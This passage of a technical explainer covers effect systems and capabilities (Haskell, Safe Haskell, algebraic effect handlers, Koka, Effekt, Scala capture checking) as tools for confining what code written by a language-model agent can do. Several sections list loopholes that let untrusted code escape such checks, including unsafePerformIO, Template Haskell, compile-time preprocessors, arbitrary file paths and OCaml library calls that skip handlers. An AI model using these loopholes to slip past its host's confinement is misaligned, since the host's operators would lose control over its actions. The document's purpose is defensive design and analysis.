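A host that requires a program of type `IO ()` has to accept all three. It can instead require a type without `IO`, but then the assistant can't write its report. Programmers can define monads that allow fewer effects than `IO`, as in ELBA, a Haskell system for confining agents.

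### Claiming purity without a check

Haskell also has a function that removes `IO` from a type without any check:

```
unsafePerformIO : IO a → a
```

Compared with `runST`, the ∀s is missing, so nothing stops a program from using it on a computation that prints, deletes files or sends mail. GHC's *Safe Haskell*, a chapter in the user guide of the main Haskell compiler, describes it as the most obvious loophole in the type system. Here is a function with a misleading type, assuming a `sendMail` function in `IO`:

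```haskell
shout :: String -> String
shout t = unsafePerformIO (do
  sendMail "someone@example.com" t
  return (map toUpper t))
```

If a function sends an email but its type leaves out that effect, it can have the same type as a function that only capitalizes text. The compiler treats the call as pure and may merge, repeat or skip it, so the email might be sent once, several times or never.

`unsafePerformIO` has legitimate uses, mostly for calling C code that behaves like a pure function. On a Haskell mailing list, in *unsafePerformIO around FFI calls*, Marlow defended a working definition of safe use, which requires that observably equivalent arguments always give observably equivalent results. He wrote that programmers normally accept a function that temporarily allocates memory on the C side, even though code in `IO`, unlike pure code, could detect the allocation by inspecting a pointer.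 No compiler checks this, so the programmer must judge whether each use is safe.

That isn't good enough when the programmer is a stranger. *Safe Haskell*, a talk by Terei, Mazières and colleagues (2011), gives the example of a website that runs plugins uploaded by its users and accepts only pure functions. With `unsafePerformIO`, a plugin of type a → a can do anything the website's process can, even though its type suggests it can do little more than return its argument. A host that runs code from a language model has the same problem.

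Safe Haskell (Terei et al., 2012) is a restricted form of the language that closes these loopholes. Code in the safe dialect can't use `unsafePerformIO` or Template Haskell, which generates code during compilation. An older edition of the GHC guide explains the ban on Template Haskell with the example of a plugin restricted to `RIO`, a wrapper around `IO` that permits only approved file operations. With Template Haskell, the plugin could access the internals of the module that defines `RIO` and wrap any `IO` action.

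Many useful libraries contain unsafe code, so Safe Haskell lets a library's author mark a module as `Trustworthy`. Safe code can then import the module, but someone has to decide whether to trust the author. According to HaskellWiki's *Safe Haskell*, if all such modules deserve that trust, the only risk in running untrusted code outside `IO` is that it may use up memory or processor time. This guarantee doesn't cover code inside `IO`, which can still perform arbitrary input and output.

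Compiling the code is a separate risk. GHC's documentation warns that a module can start arbitrary processes during compilation, for example through an option that names a custom preprocessor. A host that compiles an agent's program therefore needs to isolate the compiler as well.

### Scratch folders and sent messages

Suppose the repository assistant needs to store intermediate files while it prepares a report. The host can imitate `runST` by creating an empty folder with a new region name, giving the program tools that work only on that folder, and deleting the folder when the program returns. If the region name appears in neither the surrounding assumptions nor the result type, the checker can mask the effects on that folder, and the program still fits the permitted footprint {read repo, write out}.

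For a folder, though, the host has to provide some of the privacy that a language provides for memory. A program can't invent a reference to a private memory location, but a path is text, so any tool that accepts arbitrary paths can open the folder. If the folder is inside the repository, `read_repo` can read it. A shell can read it wherever it is. Even if the agent has no other tools, a backup program might copy the files before the host deletes them.

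Deletion also matters more for folders than for memory, where it only saves space. Lucassen notes that a compiler can reclaim a private region of memory even if the result still contains a reference to it, because the types guarantee that nothing will follow that reference. Files left on disk remain readable to anyone who finds them, so the host has to delete the folder even when it stops the program halfway. If it does, and no other program accesses the folder before then, the scratch folder is about as private as the temporary allocation in Marlow's example, though someone watching the disk's free space could still detect it.

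None of this works for `send_mail`. Its region appears in Γ, in the tool's own type, so the checker can't mask the effect. Giving each message a fresh region name would formally satisfy the rule, but the rule is sound only if a private region becomes inaccessible when the program ends. Once the assistant has sent a message, the host can delete the copy in the outbox, but the recipient still has theirs. The host could instead give the tool a handler that saves a draft, and then no message would leave the machine.

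## What do algebraic effects and handlers add?

In the effect systems described so far, calling `send_mail` sends mail. With algebraic effects, the program instead performs an operation, which is a typed request for an effect, and separate code called a handler determines what the request does. One handler might send the message and another might save it as a draft. The program's text stays the same, but the combined effects of program and handler differ, and a checker can compute them.

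### Operations and equations

Gordon Plotkin and John Power laid the groundwork in the early 2000s. Moggi's monads describe how to chain effectful computations together, but not where the effects come from. Plotkin and Power started with the operations that cause effects and added equations for how those operations behave. Bauer (2018), in *What is algebraic about algebraic effects and handlers?*, lists four equations for a single memory location with the operations `get` and `put`:

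1. Two `get`s in a row give the same answer, so one is enough.
2. Putting back the value that a `get` has just returned changes nothing.
3. A `get` straight after `put s` returns s.
4. If one `put` directly follows another, the first is redundant.

With these equations, any program built from `get`, `put` and `return` reduces to one `get`, one `put` and a result. This amounts to a function from the old state to a new state and a result, so the operations and equations are enough to recover the state monad from the previous section.

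Input and output have no such equations. Sending the same email twice isn't equivalent to sending it once, so a compiler must not merge two sends into one.

Raising an exception also fits the theory, as an operation with nothing after it, but catching one doesn't. If a program chooses between M and N and then continues with some code E, it could equally choose between "M then E" and "N then E". Every operation that equations can describe allows the surrounding code to move inside in this way. A program that catches exceptions might run M, fall back on N if M raises an exception, and then continue with E. If E moved inside, the fallback would also catch exceptions raised by E, which would change the program's meaning.

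Plotkin and Matija Pretnar solved this in 2009, and their *Handling Algebraic Effects* (2013) gives the full version. They treat a handler as a new interpretation of the operations, and handling a program means running it under that interpretation. This works for any algebraic effect, and their examples include timeouts, rollback and redirecting a program's output.

The new interpretation should satisfy the equations. *No value restriction is needed for algebraic effects and handlers* (Kammar and Pretnar, 2016) describes a handler that answers every read with `true` and ignores every write. It breaks the third equation, so Plotkin and Pretnar would call it incorrect. They show that correctness can be undecidable. Their 2009 language restricted how programmers could define handlers, but their 2013 language accepts any definition and leaves open who should check that it is correct. Eff, a research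 language that Pretnar built with Andrej Bauer, also accepts any handler, and programmers who want the equations to hold have to prove separately that they do. So a handler that silently discards the repository assistant's reports can pass a type checker.

### Running a handled program

An operation signature op : α → β gives the type of the request's argument and the type of its answer. The assistant's tools become three operations (leaving the shell aside):

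```
read_repo : text → text
write_out : (text, text) → nothing
send_mail : (text, text) → nothing
```

The effect set in a type now lists operations by name, as in {read_repo, write_out}, and such a list is called an effect row. When a program performs an operation, it pauses. The handler receives the argument and the continuation (or resumption), which is a function that takes the answer and runs the rest of the program. Here is a handler that turns emails into drafts, with `k` as the continuation:

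```
drafts = handler
  send_mail (to, text), k  →  let d = write_out ("draft.txt", text) in k ()
  return x                 →  x
```

The second clause says what to do with the program's final result, which in this case is to leave it alone. Bauer and Pretnar (2013), in *An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers*, give rules for running such code in a small version of Eff. Slightly simplified, they are:

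```
Operation    with H handle (let y = op v in e)
             becomes  H's clause for op, with v as the argument
                      and  k = λy. with H handle e

Forwarding   with H handle (let y = op v in e), if H has no clause for op,
             becomes  let y = op v in (with H handle e)

Return       with H handle v
             becomes  H's return clause, with x = v
```

The first rule puts H back around the rest of the program inside `k`. Handlers that do this are called deep, and handle every matching request in the program, while shallow handlers handle only the first.

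Here is a three-line program running under `drafts`:

```
1  with drafts handle
     let t = read_repo "README.md" in
     let u = send_mail ("lead@example.com", t) in
     "done"

2  let t = read_repo "README.md" in                      forwarding
   with drafts handle
     let u = send_mail ("lead@example.com", t) in
     "done"

3  with drafts handle                                    host returns "Hello"
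     let u = send_mail ("lead@example.com", "Hello") in
     "done"

4  let d = write_out ("draft.txt", "Hello") in           operation
   k ()                    where k = λu. with drafts handle "done"

5  with drafts handle "done"                             host writes the file

6  "done"                                                return
```

The handler has no clause for `read_repo`, so that request goes out to the host. In step 4, the clause's own code runs outside the handler, so its `write_out` also goes to the host. If the program sent a second email, `drafts` would catch that one too, because `k` contains the handler. (It would overwrite the first draft, so a real version would need a new file name each time.)

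A handler can call `k` once, several times or not at all. If it never calls `k`, it abandons the rest of the program, as an exception handler does. If it calls `k` twice, the rest of the program runs twice, which is useful for trying out alternatives, but any later request that reaches the host also happens twice. A row doesn't record how often an operation may occur.

Bauer argues that real effects at the boundary with the outside world can't be handlers, because no continuation is available there. If one were, he says, a program could launch missiles and then start again from before the launch. So an agent's handler can replay or undo only what it simulates.

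### The typing rule for handlers

Handling removes the operations that H deals with and adds whatever H's own code does:

```
Handling       given     Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε
                         H turns results of type τ into results of type τ′
                         H's own code has the effects ε_H
               conclude  Γ ⊢ with H handle e : τ′ ! (ε minus ops(H)) ∪ ε_H
```

Here ops(H) is the set of operations for which H has a clause. Calls to `k` don't count towards ε_H, because `k` runs the rest of the program under H, and the conclusion already covers those effects.

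The three-line program has the row {read_repo, send_mail}, which exceeds the assistant's permitted footprint. Under `drafts`, the rule removes `send_mail` and adds `write_out`, giving {read_repo, write_out}, so the host can now accept the program.

In Bauer and Pretnar's version of the rule, every operation in ε must either have a clause in H or appear in the final row. In one of their examples, a handler catches all reads and updates of a memory location but updates that location itself in its return clause. The final row is {update}, because a handler can't hide an effect by catching a request and then making the same request itself.

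Unlike masking, which drops an effect that still happens, the handling rule drops an operation because no such request gets past the handler.

Kammar and Pretnar prove a safety theorem for a system of this kind and checked the proof by machine. A program of type τ ! ε is always in one of three situations:

- It can take a step, and the resulting program still has type τ ! ε.
- It has finished with a value of type τ.
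- It is performing an operation in ε, with an argument of the right type, and the rest of the program will have type τ ! ε once an answer of the right type arrives.

Like Lucassen's step-by-step argument, the theorem also covers programs that never finish or that the host stops partway. It applies again after each request the host answers, so every request the program makes is in ε. As before, the host has to make sure that carrying out `write_out` does nothing else.

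### One program, two places to write

Here is the assistant's basic job again:

```
let t = read_repo "README.md" in
let u = write_out ("report.txt", t) in
"finished"
```

If nothing handles `write_out`, the request reaches the host, which writes the file to the real disk. The program's type is `text ! {read_repo, write_out}`.

To keep the report in memory, the host can wrap the same program in a handler that passes along a collection of files, `s`:

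```
store = handler
  write_out (name, text), k  →  λs. (k ()) (add (name, text) s)
  return x                   →  λs. (x, s)

(with store handle program) empty
```

Each clause produces a function that takes the current files. Suppose the README contains "Hello". When the program performs `write_out`, the clause gives a function from `s` to `(k ()) (add ("report.txt", "Hello") s)`. The host has supplied the collection `empty`, so `k ()` resumes the program and the resulting function receives a collection with one file. When the program finishes, the return clause pairs its result, "finished", with the collection containing `report.txt`, and this pair is the final value. Plotkin and Pretnar call this technique parameter passing. Kammar and Pretnar prove that a handler built this way for `get` and `set` behaves exactly like ordinary changeable memory.

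| Where the report goes | Type of the whole expression |
|---|---|
| real disk | text ! {read_repo, write_out} |
| in-memory store | (text, files) ! {read_repo} |

The program's text is identical in both rows of the table. The second version's effects don't include `write_out` because `store` catches that operation and doesn't perform it itself. The safety theorem therefore guarantees, before the run, that this version won't request any change to the output folder. The host can run the program, inspect the report and then decide whether to save it.

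An in-memory run can behave differently from a real one. A real disk may be full, and in an in-memory run, another tool that looks for `report.txt` in the output folder won't find it. The row {read_repo} also no longer shows that the program asked to write, which matters if the host has rules about requests as well as about changes to the disk.

### Languages with handlers

Languages differ in whether their types show effects. Eff infers effects, so programmers don't have to write them down. Bauer and Pretnar call its effect system descriptive because it reports what a program may do, whereas a Haskell monad prescribes it. They envisage inference that never fails, though its result may sometimes be uninformative.

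Koka and Frank also track effects, but they read an unmarked function type differently. Tang and colleagues compare them on `map`, which applies a function to every item in a list:

```
map : (a → b) → List a → List b
```

In Koka, an arrow with no annotation means a function with no effects. If `map` is written with such arrows, a programmer can't pass `read_repo` to it to read a list of files, and would have to give `map` a type with a row variable (a placeholder for further effects). In Frank, an unmarked arrow means that the function may have whatever effects the surrounding code allows, so the same call is allowed. Frank's compiler inserts the row variables itself, and they sometimes appear in error messages even though the programmer never wrote them.

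OCaml 5 has handlers but doesn't track effects in its types. A function that performs `write_out` can have the same type as one that does nothing, and if a request has no handler, the program fails with an exception at run time. The `store` example would work in OCaml, but the two versions would have no rows to compare. Tang and colleagues explain that adding a traditional effect system to established languages is difficult because programmers would have to annotate millions of lines of existing code.

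Wrapping an untrusted OCaml program in handlers doesn't confine it, because OCaml's ordinary library functions for opening files and printing don't go through handlers. In Eff, by contrast, operations are the only way to cause an effect.

### Handlers for scripts that call language models

*Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) uses handlers in Python, which has no effect types either, for scripts that call language models. The aim is to change how a script runs without editing it. One small example script requests topics in a research area from a model, then a description of each. Each call takes about two seconds, and the whole script takes about 20. The descriptions don't depend on one another, so requesting them in parallel would cut the total to about five seconds. However, that usually means filling the script with code to manage parallel tasks.

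In Wang's design, an operation is an object that the script calls like a function, and a handler is a Python class. Python's `with` blocks put handlers on a stack, and each request goes to the topmost handler that accepts it. Any request that handler makes goes to the handlers below it, much as the code in a clause of `drafts` runs outside `drafts`. One handler sends model calls in parallel, and another replays recorded answers for testing. A third keeps printed results in the original order even when the answers arrive out of order.

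The case study is Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes several next steps for a problem, scores them and continues from the best. Wang applied it to the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, with the model Qwen-Turbo. The same search script ran with a parallel handler and with a sequential one:

| Numbers | Parallel | Sequential | Speed-up |
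|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 10, 13 | 36.93 s | 412.57 s | 11.17× |
| 2, 10, 10, 13 | 34.16 s | 458.03 s | 13.41× |
| 5, 6, 8, 13 | 35.01 s | 464.54 s | 13.27× |

Wang gives an average speed-up of 10.88×, but the three figures in the table average about 12.6×. The test is small, and the speed-up comes from making model calls in parallel, which a programmer could also do without handlers. The handlers allowed the calls to run in parallel without changes to the search script.

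Wang's handlers resume the script once per request. Resuming it several times would suit backtracking searches, but Python can't do this without changes to its runtime. More importantly for a host, a Python script can open a file or a network connection without performing any of Wang's operations. The design helps cooperative programmers organize their code, but it gives no guarantee about code a model wrote.

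### A governing handler

In *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, a preprint from the company Mashin, McCann (2026) proposes wrapping one governing layer around all of an AI workflow's effects, including memory access, tool calls and calls to language models. The layer takes an existing handler and returns a governed one. Before each request, it runs four checks, including one on trust and one on permissions. If they all pass, the original handler carries out the request and the layer records it. If any check fails, the workflow loops silently forever.

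McCann proves two main theorems, both checked in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). The safety theorem is that no governed workflow acts on the outside world without prior authorization, whatever the program and the original handler. The transparency theorem is that if every check passes, the workflow gives the same results as it would without the layer, apart from the extra records.

I would expect most of the practical difficulty to lie outside these theorems.

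The safety theorem doesn't guarantee that the checks are any good, since a layer that approves everything satisfies it. Its definition of safety is also fairly weak. As printed, it allows permission to persist after an action, so a run that passed one check and then acted repeatedly without further checks would count as safe. McCann built the layer to check every request, but the definition doesn't require this.

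The transparency theorem covers only runs in which no check fails. When a check does fail, a handler could pass an error message to `k`. The agent could read this refusal and respond to it, which would often be better for the agent than an endless loop.

Both theorems concern a mathematical model of the system. They assume that the real runtime sends every effect through the layer and implements the layer faithfully. The safety theorem also assumes that the workflow's supposedly pure modules really are pure, and McCann leaves enforcing this to a companion paper. As evidence that the model matches the deployed runtime, McCann reports no disagreements between the two on more than 70,000 randomly generated sequences of requests.

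The layer makes its decisions while the workflow runs, unlike the typing rule for handlers, so the host has no effect row to compare with the permitted footprint beforehand. McCann's policies are based on a request's kind, its trust level and the capabilities involved. Once they allow a call to an MCP tool, they don't limit what the server does with it.

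## How is an effect assigned to a function that calls code it has not seen?

Every tool and handler so far has had a fixed list of effects. Many useful functions have no such list, because they call whatever function the caller passes in. The usual example is the `map` function from the previous section. An agent's host might also offer a helper called `retry`, which calls a tool up to `n` times until it succeeds:

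```
retry = λ(tool, n).
  if n = 0 then "failed" else
  let r = tool () in
  if ok r then r else retry (tool, n - 1)
```

The argument `tool` is a function that takes nothing and returns text, such as `λu. read_repo "README.md"`. The developer of `retry` has to give `retry` a type before knowing which tools agents will pass to it.

Under the rules so far, that type must name one effect set for `tool`. If the set is empty, `retry` works only on functions without effects, which rarely need retrying. If the set is {read_repo, write_out, send_mail}, sub-effecting lets programs pass in any of the three tools. But every call to `retry` then has all three effects, so the host would reject the repository assistant even if it only retried a read. The developer could write a separate copy of `retry` for each set, but three tools already give eight possible sets.

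### Effect variables

Lucassen and Gifford solved this with effect polymorphism, in which a type can contain a variable that stands for an effect set:

```
map   : ∀α β ε. (α → β ! ε, list α) → list β ! ε
retry : ∀ε. (nothing → text ! ε, number) → text ! ε
```

Here α and β stand for any types and ε for any effect set. In both types, ε appears once on the argument and once on the whole function, so the function has whatever effects its argument has. Lucassen remarks on how similar types and effects are, and he found that the constructs logicians had already developed for writing functions generic in their types also work for effects.

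At each call, the checker replaces the variables with particular types and sets:

| Function passed to `map` | Its type | ε | The call's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `length` | text → number ! ∅ | ∅ | list number ! ∅ |
| `read_repo` | text → text ! {read_repo} | {read_repo} | list text ! {read_repo} |
| `λa. send_mail (a, "Build failed")` | text → nothing ! {send_mail} | {send_mail} | list nothing ! {send_mail} |

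The first two calls fit the assistant's permitted footprint, but the third doesn't. If the function ran a shell command, ε would include almost any effect.

The checker needs two more rules, one to introduce the ∀ and one to remove it:

```
Generalize     given     Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ∅
                         ε does not appear in Γ
               conclude  Γ ⊢ e : (∀ε. τ) ! ∅

Instantiate    given     Γ ⊢ e : (∀ε. τ) ! ε₁
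               conclude  Γ ⊢ e : (τ with ε₂ in place of ε) ! ε₁
```

The type checker checks the body of `retry` once, treating ε as an unknown set of effects. The call to `tool` and the recursive call each contribute ε, so their union is ε.

*Remarks on Algebraic Reconstruction of Types and Effects* (2026) discusses an early language by Jouvelot and Gifford in which programmers wrote effect-polymorphic functions themselves. Many of the systems that built on it used effects only inside the compiler, hidden from programmers. According to the paper, wider interest in user-facing effects came much later, for example with algebraic effects.

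The type of `retry` doesn't record whether its tool is safe to repeat, so a program with permission to send mail may retry `send_mail` and deliver the same message twice.

### What the quantifier guarantees

Because the type of `retry` holds for every ε, `retry` can cause the effects in ε only by calling `tool`. When ε is empty, the type means that neither `tool` nor `retry` has any effects, so the code of `retry` itself must have none. If a developer added a call to `send_mail` to the body, the effect set would become ε ∪ {send_mail}, and the checker would reject the type above.

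The function still decides whether to call its argument, how often, and with what input. Suppose a helper has the type ∀ε. (text → text ! ε) → text ! ε. If a program passes `read_repo` to the helper, the helper can read any file in the repository, because it chooses the path. If a program passes λu. read_repo "README.md" to `retry`, then `retry` can read only that file, though both calls have the effect {read_repo}.

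A polymorphic function also shouldn't be able to find out what ε is. Biernacki, Piróg and colleagues (2018), in *Handle with Care*, make this precise with an example that looks like this for the assistant. Let `f` be any function of type ∀ε. (nothing → text ! ε) → text ! ε, and let `canned` be a handler that answers every `read_repo` request with "Hello". Then these two programs should be interchangeable:

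```
f (λu. "Hello")

with canned handle f (λu. read_repo "README.md")
```

The first argument has no effects and the second performs an operation, but `f` can't behave differently because of that. Biernacki and colleagues developed a method for proving such equivalences and checked their model of the language in Coq. So when a host tests `f` with canned answers, `f` isn't reacting to the handler.

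### Rows

A function that takes two other functions is harder to type. This one gets some text, passes it on and logs that it has finished:

```
relay = λ(get, put).
  let t = get () in
  let u = put t in
  write_out ("log.txt", "done")
```

*Koka* (Leijen, 2014) compares three ways to type a function like this. The most direct is to give `get` the effects ε₁, `put` the effects ε₂, and the whole function the effects ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ {write_out}. This is precise, but it makes types hard to infer. If the checker has only the constraint ε₁ ∪ ε₂ = {read_repo}, the read could belong to ε₁, to ε₂ or to both, and the constraint does not determine which.

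The second way is to give the function a single set ε₃ and attach the conditions ε₁ ⊆ ε₃, ε₂ ⊆ ε₃ and {write_out} ⊆ ε₃ to its type. An earlier version of Koka did this, and Leijen found that the conditions often became complicated. He also notes that combining polymorphism with subtyping can make type inference undecidable.

Koka now uses row polymorphism. A closed row such as {read_repo, write_out} lists everything allowed. An open row such as {read_repo, write_out | μ} ends in a variable that stands for further operations. The type of `relay` uses the same open row three times:

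```
relay : ∀μ. (nothing → text ! {write_out | μ},
             text → nothing ! {write_out | μ}) → nothing ! {write_out | μ}
```

This looks too strict, since `get` and `put` rarely have the same effects. But Koka also infers open rows for the functions that a program passes in. Suppose `get` reads the README and `put` mails it. Their rows are {read_repo | μ₁} and {send_mail | μ₂}, and the checker has to make both equal to {write_out | μ}. The order of different operations doesn't matter, so the solution is:

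```
μ   =  {read_repo, send_mail | μ₃}
μ₁  =  {write_out, send_mail | μ₃}
μ₂  =  {write_out, read_repo | μ₃}
```

The call has the row {write_out, read_repo, send_mail | μ₃}. Nothing constrains μ₃, so the host can treat it as empty. The row then contains the same three operations as the union.

Unlike a set, a row in Koka can contain the same operation more than once. Leijen calls the repeats duplicate labels, and other authors call such rows scoped. One advantage is that inference has fewer possible answers. When the checker has to match {write_out | μ} with {write_out}, treating them as sets would allow μ to be empty or to contain `write_out` again. With duplicates, μ must be empty, because a second `write_out` would make the rows different.

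Duplicates also help with the types of handlers. Here is a handler that discards everything a program writes, together with a function that runs its argument under it:

```
mute = handler
  write_out (name, text), k  →  k ()
  return x                   →  x

quietly = λf. with mute handle f ()

quietly : ∀α μ. (nothing → α ! {write_out | μ}) → α ! μ
```

The type of `quietly` removes one `write_out` from the row. Leijen gives the example of `catch`, which removes one exception effect but also runs recovery code that may itself raise an exception. In that case μ also contains the exception effect, so the argument's row has it twice. Leijen points out that some other row systems couldn't type this program because they require that μ not contain the effect being removed.

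Koka lacks a direct way to state that an effect is absent. A programmer can't write "anything except mail" and has to list the allowed operations in a closed row. Leijen considered this less modular but had not found it a problem in practice. Listing the allowed operations suits the host, whose permitted footprint is a closed row anyway.

### When a handler catches the wrong request

Because each request goes to the nearest handler with a clause for it, things can go wrong when a polymorphic function uses a handler internally. Suppose a library function applies `f` to each item and writes a progress note first, and the developer later mutes the notes:

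```
each = λ(f, xs).
  quietly (λu. map (λx. let v = write_out ("progress.txt", x) in f x, xs))
```

A program uses it to copy files into the output folder:

```
each (λp. write_out (p, read_repo p), ["README.md"])
```

The progress note goes to `mute`, which discards it as intended. The call to `read_repo` passes through to the host. The program then calls `write_out` to write its copy of the README, but the nearest handler for `write_out` is still `mute`, which discards the copy too. The program finishes normally without writing a file.

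Accidental handling occurs when a function intercepts an effect that its caller's code meant for another handler. Zhang and Myers (2019), in *Abstraction-Safe Effect Handlers via Tunneling*, give the example of a `map` whose internal iterator signals the end of the list with an exception. If the caller's function raises the same exception, `map` may handle it as though the list had ended. They also compare two functions that count the tree items that pass a test. One counts requests from an iterator and the other uses recursion, but callers should be able to swap them. If the test itself makes the same kind of request, however, the first function counts too many items.

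Accidental handling can't take the program outside the footprint that the host's check permits, because the row still includes the effects of the handler's own code. But it can make the program do the wrong thing, such as lose a report, without anyone seeing an error.

Koka's rows actually give the problem away. The most general type of `each` is

```
each : ∀β μ. (text → β ! {write_out | μ}, list text) → list β ! μ
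```

so the copying program has the row {read_repo}, with no `write_out`. That is accurate, because it writes nothing. But the type also exposes an internal detail of `each`, which callers have to know about. Biernacki and colleagues make the same observation about a function that counts how often another function uses its argument.

They repair it with an operator called lift. Any `write_out` request made inside `lift write_out (...)` skips the nearest handler for that operation and goes to the next one. If the developer replaces `f x` with `lift write_out (f x)`, `each` gets the type that callers would expect:

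```
each : ∀β μ. (text → β ! μ, list text) → list β ! μ
```

In the copying program, μ is now {read_repo, write_out}. The code inside `quietly` has the row {write_out, write_out, read_repo}. The first `write_out` is for the note and the second is for the copy. The handler removes the first, and the second reaches the host. A set couldn't contain two separate `write_out` entries. Leijen had sketched a similar operator for exceptions in 2014 without formalizing it. In a follow-up, *Abstracting Algebraic Effects*, Biernacki, Piróg and colleagues (2019) use typed coercions to control which handlers receive which requests.

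Zhang and Myers object that this approach either exposes the internal handler or relies on the library's developer to insert lifts. With their fix, tunneling, a handler catches only requests whose effects are visible in the types of the surrounding code. Inside `each`, the effects of `f` appear in its type only as ε, so `mute` can't catch them.

The compiler implements this by giving each function that performs an operation a hidden argument containing the handler for that operation. Programmers don't have to change their code. If the programmer doesn't name a handler, the compiler picks the nearest one that encloses the request in the program's text. The copying function is outside `each`, so its `write_out` goes to the caller's handler, however deep in the library the call happens. Zhang and Myers prove, again with Coq, that polymorphic functions in their core language hide their internal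 use of effects.

Even if a function is passed the right handler, a program could store the function while that handler is active and call it after the handled block has ended. The handler would then have no paused program to resume or return to. Zhang and Myers therefore record in a function's type which handlers it needs, and the type checker rejects programs that use the function after their blocks have ended.

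### Checked exceptions in Java

Tunneling began with exceptions. *Accepting Blame for Safe Tunneled Exceptions* (Zhang, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 2016) added it to the language Genus. Most programmers have also encountered effect types through exceptions. *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects* (Rytz, Odersky and Haller, 2012) described Java's checked exceptions as the only effect system in a widely used industrial language.

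A Java method must either catch a checked exception or declare it in a `throws` clause. A developer could write `retry` in two ways:

```java
<T> T retryM(Tool<T> tool, int n) throws Exception

<T, E extends Exception> T retryP(ToolE<T, E> tool, int n) throws E
```

The first version accepts tools that throw anything, but every caller must deal with the general type `Exception`, even if its tool throws nothing. The second version has an effect variable, `E`, and needs a special interface, `ToolE`, with an extra parameter for the exception. A Java method can be generic only in a fixed number of exception types, so a tool that throws two unrelated ones doesn't fit `retryP` precisely.

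According to Rytz and colleagues, programmers often avoid the polymorphic version because it is verbose, and often copy `throws` clauses from the methods they call. They add that complaints about checked exceptions discouraged language designers from adopting effect systems. They don't measure how often programmers avoid the polymorphic version. Their assessment is still a useful warning, because the theory behind `retryP` was over twenty years old by then and the syntax seems to have mattered more.

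Their own proposal has a second kind of function type, whose effects automatically include those of its argument, so a `map` with this type needs no effect variable. They implemented this as a Scala compiler plugin and used it to check exceptions in the core of Scala's collections library.

### Contextual polymorphism

The language Effekt also avoids effect variables, by treating effects as capabilities. Tang and Lindley (2025), in *Rows and Capabilities as Modal Effects*, explain how this works in System C, the small calculus behind Effekt. In that style, `retry` has the type

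```
retry : (number, tool : nothing ⇒ text) ⇒ text
```

The double arrow marks a second-class function, which a program can call or pass along but can't return. Such a function may use any capability available where it is defined. Suppose a program passes `retry` a function that uses the capability `mail`. The checker computes the capability set {mail} for that function and adds it to the set for the whole call. The type of `retry` doesn't include `mail`. This is called contextual polymorphism, and it works because `retry` can't keep the function after it returns, so every use of `mail` happens during a call whose capability set already includes it.

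Each handler in System C creates a new capability with a unique label at run time. Only that handler can receive requests made through the capability, which prevents accidental handling. *Effekt*, a paper on a Scala library of the same name, credits Zhang and Myers as an inspiration for its effect system.

The cost appears when a function has to return another function. Suppose `persistent` takes a tool and returns a version that retries three times:

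```
with rows   persistent : ∀μ. (nothing → text ! μ) → (nothing → text ! μ)
System C    persistent : (tool : nothing ⇒ text) ⇒ (nothing ⇒ text at {tool})
```

In System C, the program has to box the result, which turns it into an ordinary value that a function can return. The boxed type has a capture set, {tool}, that lists the capabilities the boxed function may use. If a program passes in a function that uses `mail`, the capture set becomes {mail}. Scala's experimental capability types also have capture sets.

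System C also assumes that a function calls each of its function arguments, so the checker counts `mail` as used when a program calls `persistent`, even if the program never calls the function that `persistent` returns. With rows, wrapping the tool has no effects, and only a call to the wrapped tool counts as using `mail`.

### Modal effect types

Tang and colleagues remove effects from the function arrow. The type checker tracks the ambient effects, the operations available at each point in the program, and a function of type A → B may use any of them. Markers called modalities change which effects are available. An absolute modality [E] replaces the ambient effects with E, while a relative modality ⟨D⟩ adds D to them.

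```
retry   : []((nothing → text, number) → text)
quietly : [](⟨write_out⟩(nothing → text) → text)
```

The empty modality `[]` means that `retry` needs no effects of its own, so a program can use it anywhere. Where `read_repo` is available, both arrows in the type of `retry` allow that effect, so the program can pass in a tool that performs `read_repo`. The type needs no effect variable because the argument and the whole function can use the same available effects.

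The argument of `quietly` runs under an extra handler, so it can use `write_out` in addition to the ambient effects. If the argument's type had the absolute modality [write_out] instead, it could write but couldn't read the repository.

Leaving off the relative modality can be unsafe. Tang and colleagues describe a function that collects all the integers its argument yields into a list. Without the modality, a program that can already yield strings could pass in a function that yields a string, and the handler would catch the string and put it in the list of integers. This is accidental handling again, but here it breaks the types of ordinary values. The modality lets the checker reject the program.

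"Modal Effect Types" proves that its system can handle every function that a row-based system can type with a single effect variable, which the paper describes as the most common case in practice. Programs that need more can still use effect variables. A prototype language works out where to add and remove modalities in expressions, so programmers mostly write them only in types.

Tang and Lindley then use a generalized version of this system to compare rows with capabilities. They translate the core calculi of Koka and Effekt into it and prove that the translations preserve both types and behaviour. Slightly simplified, function types become:

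```
Koka      A → B ! E       becomes  [E](A → B)
Effekt    (A, f : T) ⇒ B  becomes  ∀f*. ⟨f*⟩(A → [f*]T → B)
```

A Koka function gets an absolute modality because it can use only the effects in its type. An Effekt function gets a relative one because it can use whatever is available around it. The translation also gives each function argument its own effect variable, `f*`. Tang and Lindley conclude that capabilities are an implicit form of effect polymorphism, which explains why Effekt programmers often don't need to write the variables.

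| Style | What `retry` needs in its type | What returning a function needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (Koka) | an effect variable on each arrow | the same variable on the returned arrow |
| Capabilities (Effekt) | nothing extra | a box and a capture set |
| Modalities | an empty modality | nothing extra, unless the function moves to a place with different effects |

For an agent, most of these annotations would be in the helper library that the host's developers write once, and the model's code would mainly call those helpers. The choice of style can still change which programs pass. Lucassen's rules accept the earlier program that defined the mail-sending function `alert` but never called it. Under modal effect types, the body of a plain function has to fit the ambient effects even if nothing calls it. If the host provides only `read_repo` and `write_out`, the program passes only if `alert`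 has the modality [send_mail].

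## Can capabilities tracked in Scala's types confine an agent?

Scala has an experimental capture checker, which adds capture sets to ordinary Scala types. Odersky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL used it to build TACIT, a server that compiles and runs programs submitted by an agent. Mostly the same group then built LACUNA, in which a running program calls a model to fill in part of the program's code.

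Both systems can confine an agent, provided that all its actions go through the compiler. But the compiler only works out which capabilities a program may use. Library code determines which files or network hosts each capability gives access to, and often checks them at run time. The compiler can therefore set a narrow limit on what a program can access only if someone has designed narrow capabilities.

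### Capturing types

A capturing type has the form `T^{x, y}`. It describes a value of type `T` that may hold the capabilities `x` and `y`. For functions, the capture set goes on the arrow:

| Type | Functions it describes |
|---|---|
| `A -> B` | pure functions, which hold no capability |
| `A ->{f} B` | functions that may use `f` but no other capability |
| `A => B` | functions that may use any capability |

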